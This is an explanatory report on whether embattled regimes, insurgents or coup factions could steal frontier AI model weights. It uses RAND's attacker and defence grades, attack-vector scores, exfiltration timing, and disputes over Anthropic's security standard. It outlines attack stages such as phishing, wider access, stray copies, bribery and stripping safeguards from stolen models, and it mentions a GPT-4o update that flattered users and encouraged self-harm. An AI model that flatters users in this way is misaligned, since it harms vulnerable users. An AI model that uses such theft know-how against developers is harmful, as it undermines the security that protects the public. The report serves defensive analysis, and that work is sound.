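# Could failing regimes and insurgents steal frontier AI model weights themselves?

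## What are model weights, and how are would-be thieves graded?

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model gives useful responses to inputs such as questions or photographs. The developer then stores the numbers as files, and anyone with those files and enough computing power can run the model. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic therefore keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models over the internet. Much of the public concern about theft is about Chinese and other state hackers, but a government close to collapse, a rebel movement or a group of officers planning a coup might also want the files. Whether any of these groups could steal them unaided depends on what the theft requires and what skills and resources the group has.

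The standard study of the problem is *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), written for the American research institute RAND. It concentrates on weights because they are the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, namely data, computing power and improvements in method. Reported training costs at the time were $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Both were frontier models, which match or exceed the most capable models of their time. The weights of such a model fill terabytes of storage, which helps the defender a little because exfiltration (copying data out of the network or building where it is kept) is easier to notice or block when there is a lot to copy.

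Someone who wanted the same model without stealing it would have to repeat all that work. According to RAND, a thief who has the weights needs only two more things. The first is the model's architecture, the structure that existed before training began, which is harder to keep secret than the weights and which a thief might work out from them. The second is computing power to run the model, which RAND estimated in 2024 would cost less than half a US cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write). That figure is a running cost and assumes access to the necessary machines. A militia with terabytes of stolen weights but no specialised chips would still have to buy, rent or borrow chips before it could make much use of the weights.

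Even so, weights are more useful to a thief with no research staff than almost anything else in an AI company. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares them with stolen know-how, such as an unpublished training technique. Weights give their holder a working capability at once, while know-how can improve successive generations of models, but only for someone who already has the chips, data and engineers to build them.

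### A stolen copy and a customer account

Ordinary customers never have access to the weights. They send requests to machines that the developer controls, and the developer can refuse those requests. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) write that this arrangement lets the developer check who customers are, monitor for misuse, enforce rules, and repair or withdraw a model that turns out to be harmful. Their example of withdrawal is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which OpenAI replaced with the previous version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning that its weights are published for download. Copies are on other people's computers, and Casper and colleagues put its downloads at more than three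 million a month.

A thief is in roughly the same position as those downloaders, except that the developer never meant to release the model. Some safeguards are separate programs that screen the model's inputs and outputs, and the thief can simply leave them off. Others are refusals that the developer trained into the weights. Removing those takes some work, but Casper and colleagues hold that enough further training on enough data can undo any model's safeguards. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds that whoever strips the safeguards from a stolen model could also distribute the result at scale. The developer would not see any of this. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) says of published models that there is no central point from which to monitor how people use the copies, and no way to recall them.

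*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that a thief doesn't face the lawsuits, lost customers and ruined reputation that a company would face if it abused its own model.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) shows the practical difference for a legitimate user. In July 2026 the company, which hosts AI models for others, tried to analyse the traces of an intrusion with commercial frontier models. The providers' safety filters blocked them because the requests were full of real attack commands and the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Staff then did the analysis with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on their own machines, so none of the data left the company. A rebel movement or a desperate government would also value the privacy and the absence of refusals, but for harmful purposes.

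Illicit use of a model differs from theft of its weights, though news reports can blur the two. In April 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that a handful of people in a private Discord chat had got into Mythos, a model that Anthropic had described as too dangerous to release. One of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, which helped them get in. The group reportedly had access, which the developer can shut off once it notices, whereas a copy of the weights lasts as long as anybody keeps it. Distillation, in which a customer collects a model's answers and trains a second model to imitate them, falls somewhere in between. Nevo and colleagues count it among the ways to steal a model's abilities, although the second model's weights differ from the original's.

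As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights. But RAND counts at least one case, arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its day leaked permanently, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in early 2024. Any judgement about who could steal frontier weights therefore has to rest on comparison with other kinds of break-in, and grading attackers helps make that comparison.

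### The three embattled actors

Three kinds of actor are in question, and "embattled actor" serves as a name for all of them.

A *failing regime* is a government that still controls ministries, security services and some revenue but is losing territory, money or the loyalty of its forces. A *rebel movement* is an armed organisation outside the state that fights to replace the government or break away from it. Some rebel movements tax and administer large areas, while others have only a few hundred members. A *coup faction* is a group inside the state, usually army or security officers, that tries to seize power by removing the leadership. It may have access to the state's equipment, but it has to plan in secret and act fast. The boundaries between these categories are loose, and an actor may move from one to another within months. For example, a coup that partly succeeds can turn into a civil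 war, with the faction as one of the armies.

Leaders who expect to lose a war have little left to protect, so the threat of sanctions, exposure or retaliation deters them less than it would a secure government. If they otherwise face exile, prison or death, even a small chance of turning the war can seem worth taking.

Any of the three may also have a patron, a foreign state that supports it and has a capable intelligence service. The actor's own capabilities are separate from what a patron could do for it.

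### RAND's five grades of attack

Nevo and colleagues sort attacking operations into five grades of "operational capacity", OC1 to OC5. The scale combines attackers' money, skill, numbers, equipment and initial access into a single measure. They describe the grades as thresholds on a continuum rather than distinct types of attacker. They developed the scale in consultation with experts, and interviewed 32 people for the whole study, including government security specialists and security staff at frontier AI companies.

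| Grade and RAND's label | People | Time | Budget for the operation | What they start with | Examples RAND gives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited security expertise | Several days | Up to $1,000 | No infrastructure and no access | Hobbyist hackers; untargeted attacks by more experienced ones |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable in security | Several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure; no access | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs |
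| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insider threats | Ten experienced professionals, or an insider | Several months | Up to $1 million | Major attack infrastructure but no access; an insider has access but far less money and skill | Well-known criminal hacker groups, "well-resourced terrorist organizations", disgruntled employees, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from hacking, human intelligence, physical operations and other fields | A year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state resources such as legal cover and interception of communications | Many leading state-sponsored groups; many foreign intelligence agencies |
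| OC5: top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few operations that the most capable states care about most |

RAND grades defences the same way, with five security levels from SL1 to SL5. A system at a given level can likely thwart operations of the same-numbered capacity: amateurs at SL1, most opportunistic professionals at SL2, crime syndicates or insiders at SL3, and most standard operations by leading state institutions at SL4. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, which it defines as a system that "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most top-priority operations.

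Each level also has a benchmark, a list of the minimum measures that experts thought a system would need, and each list includes everything in the lists before it. The benchmark for SL3 includes two independent layers of security, the one for SL4 four and the one for SL5 eight. At SL5 the weights would also be kept on a network cut off from the outside world, except where customers are using the model. RAND says the benchmarks are a rough guide, not a complete standard or a compliance regime.

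Operations are graded by the definition of each level, not by its label, which can mislead. Nevo and colleagues call each label an intuitive example and say that the definition supersedes it. A rebel movement can therefore qualify as OC3 without being a crime syndicate or an insider, and a spy agency does not qualify as OC4 just by being a spy agency. An OC3 operation has the strength of ten professionals with months and a million dollars, and an OC4 operation has that of a hundred with a year, ten million dollars and a state behind them. Because the definitions cover operations "comparable to" such a team, six people with unusually good tools could count as ten.

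The grades are also cumulative, so an OC4 operation can do everything an OC3 operation can, including recruiting an insider, and more. An attacker with the resources of a state may therefore get in with a stolen password that an amateur could have used, and the simplicity of the method would be no evidence of who was behind it.

RAND grades each operation, not the country or organisation behind it. In its examples, the same hacker group can appear under OC2 when it attacks at random and under OC3 when it picks a target and works at it. The top cyber-capable states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while OC5 covers only the handful of projects that matter most to them. An embattled actor's total wealth is therefore a poor guide to the grade of operation it could carry out. A government may spend billions on a war and still have nobody to spare for a year's work against one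 company in California. The relevant measure is the best single operation such an actor could mount against an AI developer while fighting for its survival.

Others now use the scale. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint the five definitions of capacity word for word and use them to set levels of protection for training methods and other know-how. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a 2025 review of AI companies' safety policies, quotes a developer that aligns its security levels with the goals and principles of RAND's levels, but not with their concrete measures.

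### The line between OC3 and OC4

RAND's definitions don't name any of the three embattled actors. The closest match is "well-resourced terrorist organizations", which RAND puts in OC3, so that is the starting presumption for rebel movements, or at least the richer ones. A failing regime is harder to place, because OC4 includes "many foreign intelligence agencies", which may not include the regime's own. A coup faction might include trained intelligence officers, but it is hard to see how it could keep a hundred of them on a secret project for a year without the leadership finding out.

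The step from OC3 to OC4 is larger than the tenfold increase in budget suggests. If "several months" means six, the labour grows twentyfold, from about five person-years to a hundred. This is probably because an OC4 operation starts with many resources that somebody has already paid for. RAND notes that a state which keeps a stock of hacking tools can mount one more attack for far less than the tools cost to develop. A movement that raised $10 million but started from nothing would match the OC4 budget and still be unable to mount an OC4 operation. Legal cover and the power to tap communications networks are even harder to buy, since they require being a state or having the help of one.

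The line itself is somewhat uncertain. The experts RAND consulted agreed fairly well about what attackers up to OC3 can do, but much less about OC4 and OC5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. OC3 also groups insiders with outside hackers because defending against them takes a comparable investment, although their methods only partly overlap. A failing regime or insurgent group that could never assemble ten expert hackers might still recruit an insider.

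Still, whether a failing regime or insurgents could steal the weights depends largely on whether the developer meets SL3. RAND lists 38 attack vectors, each a single kind of step that brings an attacker closer to the weights, and judges eight of them likely infeasible up to OC3 but feasible above it. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) relays that security reviews described in the Financial Times put both companies at or just below SL3. An OC3 operation will probably fail against a developer that meets SL3, so an embattled actor would need the means of a capable state. If the developer falls short, ten good hackers or a single well-placed employee might be enough.

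## What does stealing weights take, and which steps need a state?

To steal model weights, a thief has to get into the developer's systems, widen that access, reach the files, copy them out and avoid discovery long enough to finish. Each of RAND's 38 attack vectors is one possible step, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a real campaign usually combines several. A rebel movement or failing regime therefore needs only one combination that works from start to finish against a particular developer.

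### The stages of a theft

Attackers have the most options when first breaking in. They can trick an employee into giving up a password, known as social engineering, exploit a flaw in software the company hasn't updated, or come in through a supplier. The thieves who took the financial data of 110 million customers of Target, an American retailer, first broke into its heating and air-conditioning contractor. Little of this takes rare skill. Nevo and colleagues mention a $400-a-month phishing service that gets past common forms of two-step login. They also describe Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers and reached sensitive information at Microsoft, Nvidia and Samsung partly through social engineering.

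The first account or machine an intruder breaks into seldom gives access to what they want, so they have to work outward from it. The hackers who attacked the Sands casino company began on a poorly protected test server and found a senior systems engineer's login there. In the breach of LastPass, a password manager, the attackers used a flaw in media software on an employee's home computer, for which a fix had been available for more than two years. They then recorded the employee's password as it was typed. Experts told Nevo and colleagues that even systems with several layers of protection may give certain staff, for example in operations or legal departments, emergency access to sensitive information. Nevo and colleagues are particularly concerned about this route because it bypasses many of the other defences.

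An attacker can reach the weights by breaking the system that controls access to them, but that is hard, and it is often easier to bypass the system. Uber's attackers got user data from backup copies in an environment that the company guarded less carefully than its main one. AI developers can make the same mistake, because training leaves behind intermediate versions of a model and researchers forget to delete "temporary" copies. Machine-learning software is another weak point, because its makers have often put speed of development ahead of security. In theory, a thief could also work out the weights from the model's answers to a very large number of questions, though expert opinions on this ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible.

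RAND's list of attack vectors has no separate category for copying the files out, though some vectors, such as planting a device inside a building, can help with it. The list also has no category for staying unnoticed, because it includes only steps that bring an attacker directly closer to the weights. Secrecy still matters a great deal in practice. The SL3 benchmark includes automatic alerts for unusual traffic. It also includes decoys, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to open, though many experts doubt that decoys work. An embattled actor may need less secrecy than a major intelligence service, because it has to stay hidden only until the copy is out, while a service that wants to keep its access for years or avoid a diplomatic crisis has to stay hidden afterwards too.

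The table below matches the nine categories to these stages. The match is approximate because RAND groups the vectors by method, target or type of access.

| Category | Vectors | What it includes | Where it mainly helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | 4 | Software flaws, with or without an available fix | Entry, wider access |
| Compromising existing credentials | 4 | Social engineering, guessed or exposed passwords, gaining further privileges from a first foothold | Entry, wider access |
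| Undermining the access control system | 4 | Broken encryption, deliberate backdoors, stolen master keys | Wider access, reaching the weights |
| Bypassing the security system | 3 | Configuration mistakes, less secure copies, neglected ways of logging in | Reaching the weights |
| AI-specific vectors | 5 | Flaws in machine-learning software; reconstructing or imitating a model from its answers | Entry, reaching the weights |
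| Nontrivial access to data or networks | 3 | Wiretaps, signals that leak from equipment, crossing into isolated networks | Reaching the weights, copying out |
| Unauthorised physical access | 7 | Planted devices, stolen laptops, break-ins, military takeover | Entry to copying out |
| Supply chain attacks | 3 | Compromised equipment, outside code or vendors | Entry, wider access |
| Human intelligence | 5 | Bribery, extortion, agents who apply for jobs, pressure on the organisation or a deal with its leaders | Any stage |

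### How RAND scored the vectors

RAND estimated how likely an operation of each grade would be to succeed with each vector. It used a scale from 1 (a chance of up to 20 percent) to 5 (more than 80 percent), with each score covering a band of 20 percentage points. The estimates drew on 32 interviews, repeated rounds of comment on draft scores, and workshops where the experts could debate one another. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. RAND then chose scores that roughly reflected the centre of opinion, rather than calculating an average, and discarded any claim that known cases contradicted.

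RAND counted an attack as a success if it directly helped the attacker towards the weights, even if several more attacks had to follow, so the scores are not the chances of stealing a model. A flaw that let the attacker move one step closer would count, but running code on a random company device with no useful permissions would not.

RAND's scores also depend on the imagined victim, an average technology company at SL1. People there log in with a password plus a text message or an app, and the IT team may take two weeks to install a software update, or a month if the update is difficult. RAND considers SL1 insufficient against all but the most trivial attackers. For attack vectors aimed at a particular defence, such as attempts to open tamper-resistant hardware, RAND instead assumed that the company had that defence.

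Each score describes whichever actor in the grade is best at that vector. This matters a lot for OC3, which includes criminal hackers, terrorist organisations and disgruntled employees. A gang of hackers may be very good at finding software flaws but have no idea how to blackmail an engineer, while an armed movement may have the opposite strengths. So the OC3 scores may not all apply to any single OC3 actor, and the hackers' scores don't apply to a rebel movement just because RAND puts rich terrorist organisations in the same grade.

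RAND's scores also take into account the attacker's willingness to go ahead, given the cost and risk, so some could be too low for people with nothing left to lose. A regime in its last months might accept a risk of exposure that would deter a criminal gang. But willingness doesn't give an attacker the necessary skill, and most of the low scores seem to reflect difficulty at least as much as caution.

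The experts agreed fairly well about ordinary hacking but differed much more over physical access, supply chains and human intelligence. They were especially split over side-channel attacks, which read secrets from things like a machine's power use or sound, and over access to large numbers of zero-days, which are software flaws that the maker does not yet know of or has not yet fixed. Unfortunately, the experts disagreed about many of the attack vectors that best separate states from everyone else.

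### Which vectors need a state?

These are the scores that Nevo and colleagues give a dozen of the 38 vectors:

| Vector | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Expanding access from a first foothold | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and exploiting individual zero-days | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribes and cooperation | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Extortion | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Additional, less secure copies | 3 | 5 | 5 |
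| Direct access to zero-days at scale | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Eavesdropping and wiretaps | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Digital access to isolated networks | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Over the full list, OC3 and OC4 differ less than their resources might suggest. Fourteen vectors have the same score in both grades. An OC3 operation scores 4 or 5 on 13 vectors and an OC4 operation on 18, so a hundred people with a year and the help of a state add only five vectors to those that will probably work. The likely reason is that the target is weak. If a convincing phone call is enough to get into a company, an intelligence agency's other capabilities add little.

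Six vectors have a gap of two points, including access to zero-days at scale. Individual zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, so an OC3 operation with a million dollars could buy some, though perhaps not the one it needed. States can get them in bulk. Chinese law, for instance, requires people who find such flaws to tell the government before they tell the company responsible. Nevo and colleagues argue that several layers of defence can stop an attacker with two zero-days, who will run out before getting through every layer, whereas an attacker with 50 can break the layers one after another. No embattled actor could buy that many in a few months.

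Wiretaps have the same scores, but for an embattled actor they may be even less promising than the 2 suggests. A failing regime can order telephone companies to cooperate only where it still governs, and the data centres that hold the leading closed models are mostly elsewhere.

Candidate placement means training people, helping them become strong applicants for sensitive jobs, and waiting for a developer to hire them. Major intelligence services can use agents they trained long before they took an interest in the company. A coup faction with only weeks or months cannot do this. Bribery and extortion take much less preparation, which is probably why OC3 does as well as OC4 on both.

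OC3 gets only a 1 for armed break-ins, even though robbers in Chicago overpowered a guard at a data centre and left with servers. It was the fourth break-in there in two years, and nothing suggests that a state helped them. But stealing servers to sell is much easier than stealing weights, which requires highly trained people who can find the machine that holds them and get usable data off it before the police arrive. Rebel movements have plenty of armed men, but not in the country where the weights are kept.

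How many vectors are closed to OC3 and open to states? Nevo and colleagues write "about a dozen" in their summary and eight in the main text. The scores give eight if OC3 has to score 1 and OC4 has to score more than 1. These eight are:

- deliberate backdoors in security products
- extraction of a model from its answers
- side-channel attacks
- evasion of electronic locks and cameras
- penetration of tamper-resistant hardware
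- armed break-ins
- candidate placement
- leverage over the organisation, for example through an investment that comes with a demand for access

If OC5 only has to score above 1, military takeover also counts and the total rises from eight to nine, still short of a dozen. Eight is the better figure for this comparison because an embattled actor's patron is unlikely to invade California to get a model.

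None of the eight is indispensable, because each has an alternative on the list. A thief who can bribe an employee, for example, doesn't need to place one. OC3 attackers do well at entry and at widening access, but badly at attacking the access control system, where none of the four vectors scores above 2. Once inside, they therefore depend heavily on mistakes, such as a forgotten copy, a wrong setting or a flaw in the machine-learning software, or on an employee who will help. No stage of the theft strictly needs a state if the target is the average company that RAND had in mind. But each mistake the developer corrects leaves the thief more dependent on methods at which states are better.

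### A chain with three links

Suppose an attacker deceives an employee, uses the employee's account to gain wider access, and then finds a less secure copy of the weights. An OC3 operation scores 5, 5 and 3 on these vectors. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.4, or about 26 percent, at the bottom of each band and 1 × 1 × 0.6, or 60 percent, at the top. An OC4 operation scores 5 on all three, so its chance is at least 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent.

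By the same method, even an OC1 amateur with $1,000 and a few days has a roughly 2 to 10 percent chance. That result is a reason for caution about the figures, which describe a company that has taken no special care of its most valuable files. A well-defended laboratory would block the attack at several steps. From SL2 upwards, the benchmarks of Nevo and colleagues call for physical security keys, which resist the usual tricks for stealing a login, and for either preventing stray copies or regularly searching for them. At SL3, employees can't make additional copies on their own, no more than 20 people can authorise or make one, and even researchers who work with the weights can't read the files directly.

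If no less secure copy exists, the chance of finding one is zero, and so is the chance of the whole chain succeeding, however gullible the staff are. The thief would then need a different chain, whose odds this calculation doesn't estimate.

Multiplying the scores also assumes that the links are independent, but a company that falls for phishing is probably careless about copies too, so success at one link makes success at the next more likely. RAND also asked its experts to account for an attacker's ability to carry out any earlier steps that a vector depends on. The 3 for finding a less secure copy may therefore already include some of the difficulty of getting in, which the multiplication would then count twice. Both effects would make the true figure higher than the product.

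Other factors lower the thief's chances. Each additional step gives the developer another chance to notice the attack, and the chain ends when the attacker finds the files, so it leaves out getting them out of the network. The OC3 scores may also belong to different actors, so a movement that is only average at each step would do worse than the figures imply.

However the links depend on one another, the chance that all three succeed can't be higher than the chance of the least likely one, or lower than the sum of the three chances minus two. For OC3 that leaves a range from zero (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.4 − 2) to 60 percent, and for OC4 from 40 percent (0.8 + 0.8 + 0.8 − 2) to nearly 100 percent. So the 26 percent for OC3 is not a safe minimum. The firmer conclusion is that the less secure copy limits what OC3 can achieve by this route, while an OC4 operation would have a substantial chance against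 the same careless company.

All of this applies to a single operation. RAND notes that the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. Two independent attempts, each with a 26 percent chance, would have a combined chance of about 45 percent. The leading cyber powers can keep trying. A regime or faction fighting for survival might get one serious attempt, and a failure would alert the developer.

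### How long does the copying take?

After finding the weights, a thief still has to get them out of the building or the network, which is slow because the files are so large. The time needed is the file size divided by the rate at which data can leave. One terabyte is a convenient example, since Nevo and colleagues wrote in 2024 that some frontier models were already that large or larger.

| Limit on outgoing data | Time to copy one terabyte |
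|---|---|
| 10 megabytes a second | About 28 hours |
| 100 kilobytes a second | About 116 days |
| 5 percent of the weights a year (an SL4 example) | 20 years |
| 1 gigabyte a month (an SL3 example, for one researcher) | About 83 years |
| 400 kilobytes an hour (an SL3 example, for one server) | About 285 years |

At 10 megabytes a second, an intruder who started on Friday night could finish before work resumed on Monday. At 100 kilobytes a second, copying would take almost four months, which is most of the several months RAND allows an OC3 operation, and the developer would have all that time to notice. The last three limits would prevent any embattled actor, and most of its enemies, from copying the full file.

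The real margins are narrower because a thief may not need the full-size model. A compressed version that stores each weight in only 4 bits can still perform decently. If the original uses 16 bits, the compressed copy is a quarter of the size, and 116 days becomes 29. Part of a model may also be useful. Nevo and colleagues therefore advise developers to assume that a thief needs no more than a tenth of the full size, and preferably to assume even less. On that assumption, the SL4 limit of 5 percent a year delays the thief for two years instead of 20. That is still longer than an OC4 operation lasts, and much longer than a government close to collapse can wait.

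At SL3, an output quota is one of several protections a developer can choose, and it applies to researchers who need to run their own programs on the weights. If 50 researchers had such quotas, as in Nevo and colleagues' example, they would together need 20 months to remove a terabyte. At SL4, the output limit covers every continuous connection between the protected machines and the outside world. The developer enforces it with hardware, such as cables that physically can't carry more data, so an intruder who takes over the software can't raise the limit.

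Experts argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them an extremely useful protection that would hardly disturb legitimate work, while others thought they would severely harm that work and still fail to stop thieves. The limits could get in the way because developers have to send answers to customers all day and researchers often want to move large amounts of data. But answers are mostly text, which takes up very little space compared with the weights.

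Network limits also can't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a storage device. The SL4 benchmark therefore bans phones, laptops and memory sticks near the machines that hold the weights, and requires developers to remove or block ports where such devices could be plugged in. It also requires guards and electronic systems that prevent any one or two people from reaching the machines without further approval, so a single bribed engineer couldn't walk in and make a copy.

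A recruited employee is less useful for stealing weights than for stealing ideas, in large part because of the weights' size. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts on the theft of know-how ranked human intelligence (spying through people) as their greatest concern, because an important technique can leak in a phone call or a conversation at a party. A terabyte of numbers is too much to pass on that way. A recruit must either be one of the few people who can copy the weights or help hackers who have found another way to get them out.

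A determined state would have trouble with these limits too. If the weights sit on an isolated network behind tamper-resistant hardware, the attacker has to cross into the network or defeat the hardware. One expert told Nevo and colleagues that classified networks that should have no contact with the internet make unintended contact about 300 times a year. Even so, an OC4 operation scores only 2 on each vector, a 20 to 40 percent chance of success. An OC3 operation scores 2 for crossing into the network and 1 for defeating the hardware.

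## How well are frontier weights protected today?

The leading AI developers probably protect their weights at about SL3, RAND's level for stopping crime syndicates and insiders, or slightly below it. Some of their competitors seem to be further behind. RAND's scores assume an average company, and the leaders are much better protected than that, so the scores overstate a thief's chances against them. It is hard to say by how much, because the evidence consists of a few outside estimates and the developers' own accounts.

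### Outside estimates

In *Security*, a conference talk on 30 May, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most frontier developers were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3. She thought a few of the most advanced might be starting on SL4, while some were at a much lower level. She named no company, and said that this was her own estimate and that none of it was publicly stated anywhere. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry who want American developers to have the option of SL5 protection. That role gives her contact with the companies, and perhaps also a reason to stress how far they have to go.

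Thiergart also said in her talk that weights were sometimes still on researchers' own hardware and laptops, although she expected developers to confine them increasingly to data centres. An OC3 operation, which depends on other people's mistakes, needs less secure copies like these.

In 2026, Faisal cited Financial Times reporting on security reviews that rated OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. If this estimate and Thiergart's are both right, the two companies made at most modest progress in the year or so between the two estimates. But Thiergart's estimate covered a group of companies, while the reviews covered only these two, and outsiders don't know whether both applied RAND's benchmarks equally strictly.

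"Just below SL3" is also ambiguous. A developer might have a slightly weak form of every SL3 measure, or it might have all but one in full. The second case could be worse, because the missing measure may be the one that would have stopped a thief.

### What Anthropic promised in May 2025

Anthropic has publicly described its defences several times since its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), which came out with the model Claude Opus 4. AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, is the company's own standard, with one part on misuse by customers and another on theft of weights. It differs from RAND's similarly named SL3, especially on insiders.

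Anthropic adopted ASL-3 as a precaution because it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 was able to significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Under the standard, Anthropic aims to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". These attackers include hacktivists, criminal hackers, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, some insiders, and state-sponsored hackers who use broad, untargeted methods.

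The standard doesn't cover three groups. The first is state-sponsored programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with new attack methods or a compromised employee. The second is the roughly ten non-state groups that, by Anthropic's count, have the resources or backing of a state and can build new attacks from zero-days. The third is "sophisticated" insiders, which Anthropic defines as anyone who has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or who can request temporary access, regardless of their skill.

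None of the three embattled actors appears by name, apart from those rebel movements that count as terrorist organisations. Applied to them, the wording gives roughly this result:

| Attempt | Does ASL-3 cover it? |
|---|---|
| A rebel movement hacks the company from outside with known methods | Yes |
| A rebel movement with a state's backing builds new attacks from zero-days | No |
| A failing regime's hackers attack many companies with ordinary methods | Yes |
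| A failing regime's hackers go after Anthropic in particular | No |
| Any of the three recruits an employee who can't get access to systems that process the weights | Yes, unless a state is behind it |
| Any of the three recruits an employee who has that access or can request it | No |
| A coup faction uses hackers from its own country's security service | Unclear, because it is neither an ordinary non-state group nor acting for the state |

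A "no" means only that Anthropic doesn't promise to stop the attempt. Every attacker faces the same defences, so a poor regime whose hackers are no better than a criminal gang's will meet most of the same obstacles. Still, the exclusions matter for a regime. Anthropic left out targeted state programmes because it expected tests to confirm that the model would not make them much more dangerous. That expectation is plausible for a major power with its own weapons scientists, but much less so for a government that is running out of money and whose scientists have fled.

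The insider exclusion matters most for this comparison. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop an insider who already has some access, whereas ASL-3 leaves out the employees best placed to take the weights, so a company could fully meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3. Those employees would be the obvious people to approach for an embattled actor that can bribe or threaten but lacks good hackers.

### The limits on outgoing data

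Anthropic introduced more than 100 new security controls for its ASL-3 standard. Under one of them, two-party control, an employee who needs the weights has to use a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission then expires. Another stops company devices from running software that Anthropic has not approved in advance. At that time, 5.2 percent of the company's employees worked on security or closely related tasks, just inside the 5 to 10 percent that the standard called for.

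Anthropic considered limits on outgoing data its most unusual control. They work like the output limits in RAND's benchmarks, but in May 2025 the company called them "preliminary" and gave no figures. It expected them to become low enough "over time" to make it very difficult for an attacker who had broken into its systems to copy the weights out unnoticed, so they were presumably not that low yet.

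Such a limit has to be very strict. Anthropic's Risk Report of February 2026 describes the weights as "multi-terabyte". If the file is three terabytes, the thief's share of outgoing traffic must stay below about 190 kilobytes a second for the copying to take at least six months. If a compressed or partial copy a tenth of the size would be enough, the limit falls to 19 kilobytes a second. A developer with millions of customers constantly sends out far more than that, so it also has to tell ordinary answers apart from stolen files.

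Nobody outside the company knows how close it has come. The February report lists the data limits among ten notable controls and says only that they make large-scale copying slower and easier to detect. Other controls on the list make a stolen password less useful. For example, staff with privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour, and sensitive systems reject requests from unapproved network locations even if the login is valid. These controls should hinder an attacker who depends on phishing, but they do much less to stop an authorised employee at an approved computer. The main obstacle for that employee is getting the second person's approval.

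### Did Anthropic meet its own standard?

Anthropic narrowed the standard on 14 May 2025, the same month it took effect. The only insiders the earlier version explicitly excluded from its scope were highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state. The new version excluded all sophisticated insiders, whether or not a state was involved.

Anthropic explains this in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. The danger behind ASL-3 was that many people might get an unguarded model, and Anthropic thought this more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that defeats the safeguards) than through theft. Few employees could steal the model, so they added little to the total risk.

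That is a reasonable judgement about the total risk from weapons. It is much less reassuring about a single armed movement that wants a copy of the weights for its own war, because that movement needs only one of those few employees. Whatever the reasons for the change, its timing also looks bad, because a standard is easier to meet after its hardest part is removed.

Other critics argued that Anthropic didn't meet even the narrower version. The attackers ASL-3 covers include corporate espionage teams, and Anthropic's models run in data centres owned by some of the world's largest technology companies, whose staff can physically reach the machines. The critics doubted that Anthropic could stop an espionage team with that kind of access, which it would have to do if ASL-3 covers such teams.

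A member of Anthropic's staff replied publicly that he thought the company was highly protected against all the groups on the list, including employees of partner organisations who can physically reach the machines but aren't authorised to see the weights. He also thought the company was broadly in line with the letter and spirit of the standard. He added that the judgement wasn't his to make, and that he didn't know all the details of how the company had checked its partners' security. He noted that a theft by an excluded attacker would still count as a security incident.

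Part of the disagreement is about who counts as an insider. Anthropic treats a data-centre operator as a third party, not an insider, and requires such partners to have equivalent controls, including protections against their own insiders. But it has not published evidence that would let an outsider check whether they do. Outside audits of Anthropic's early designs led to important suggestions for improvement, and the company admitted in 2025 that it was still working to reduce exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

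Neither side has proved its case. The critics have shown that the promise is hard to verify and that its wording could cover very strong attackers, but they haven't shown that anyone could get the weights out of a partner's data centre. The dispute matters to a failing regime or insurgent group mainly if it can recruit someone at a cloud company, where there are more people to choose from than the few at Anthropic who handle the weights.

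### SL4 as a recommendation

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 8 July 2026, separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For two levels of capability, it recommends that the industry have security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

- *Novel weapons.* A model reaches this threshold if it can replace the rare experts who would otherwise be needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons with catastrophic potential.
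- *Automated research.* A model reaches this threshold if it can replace Anthropic's whole research staff at competitive cost. The threshold also counts as met if AI progress runs at double its earlier pace and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

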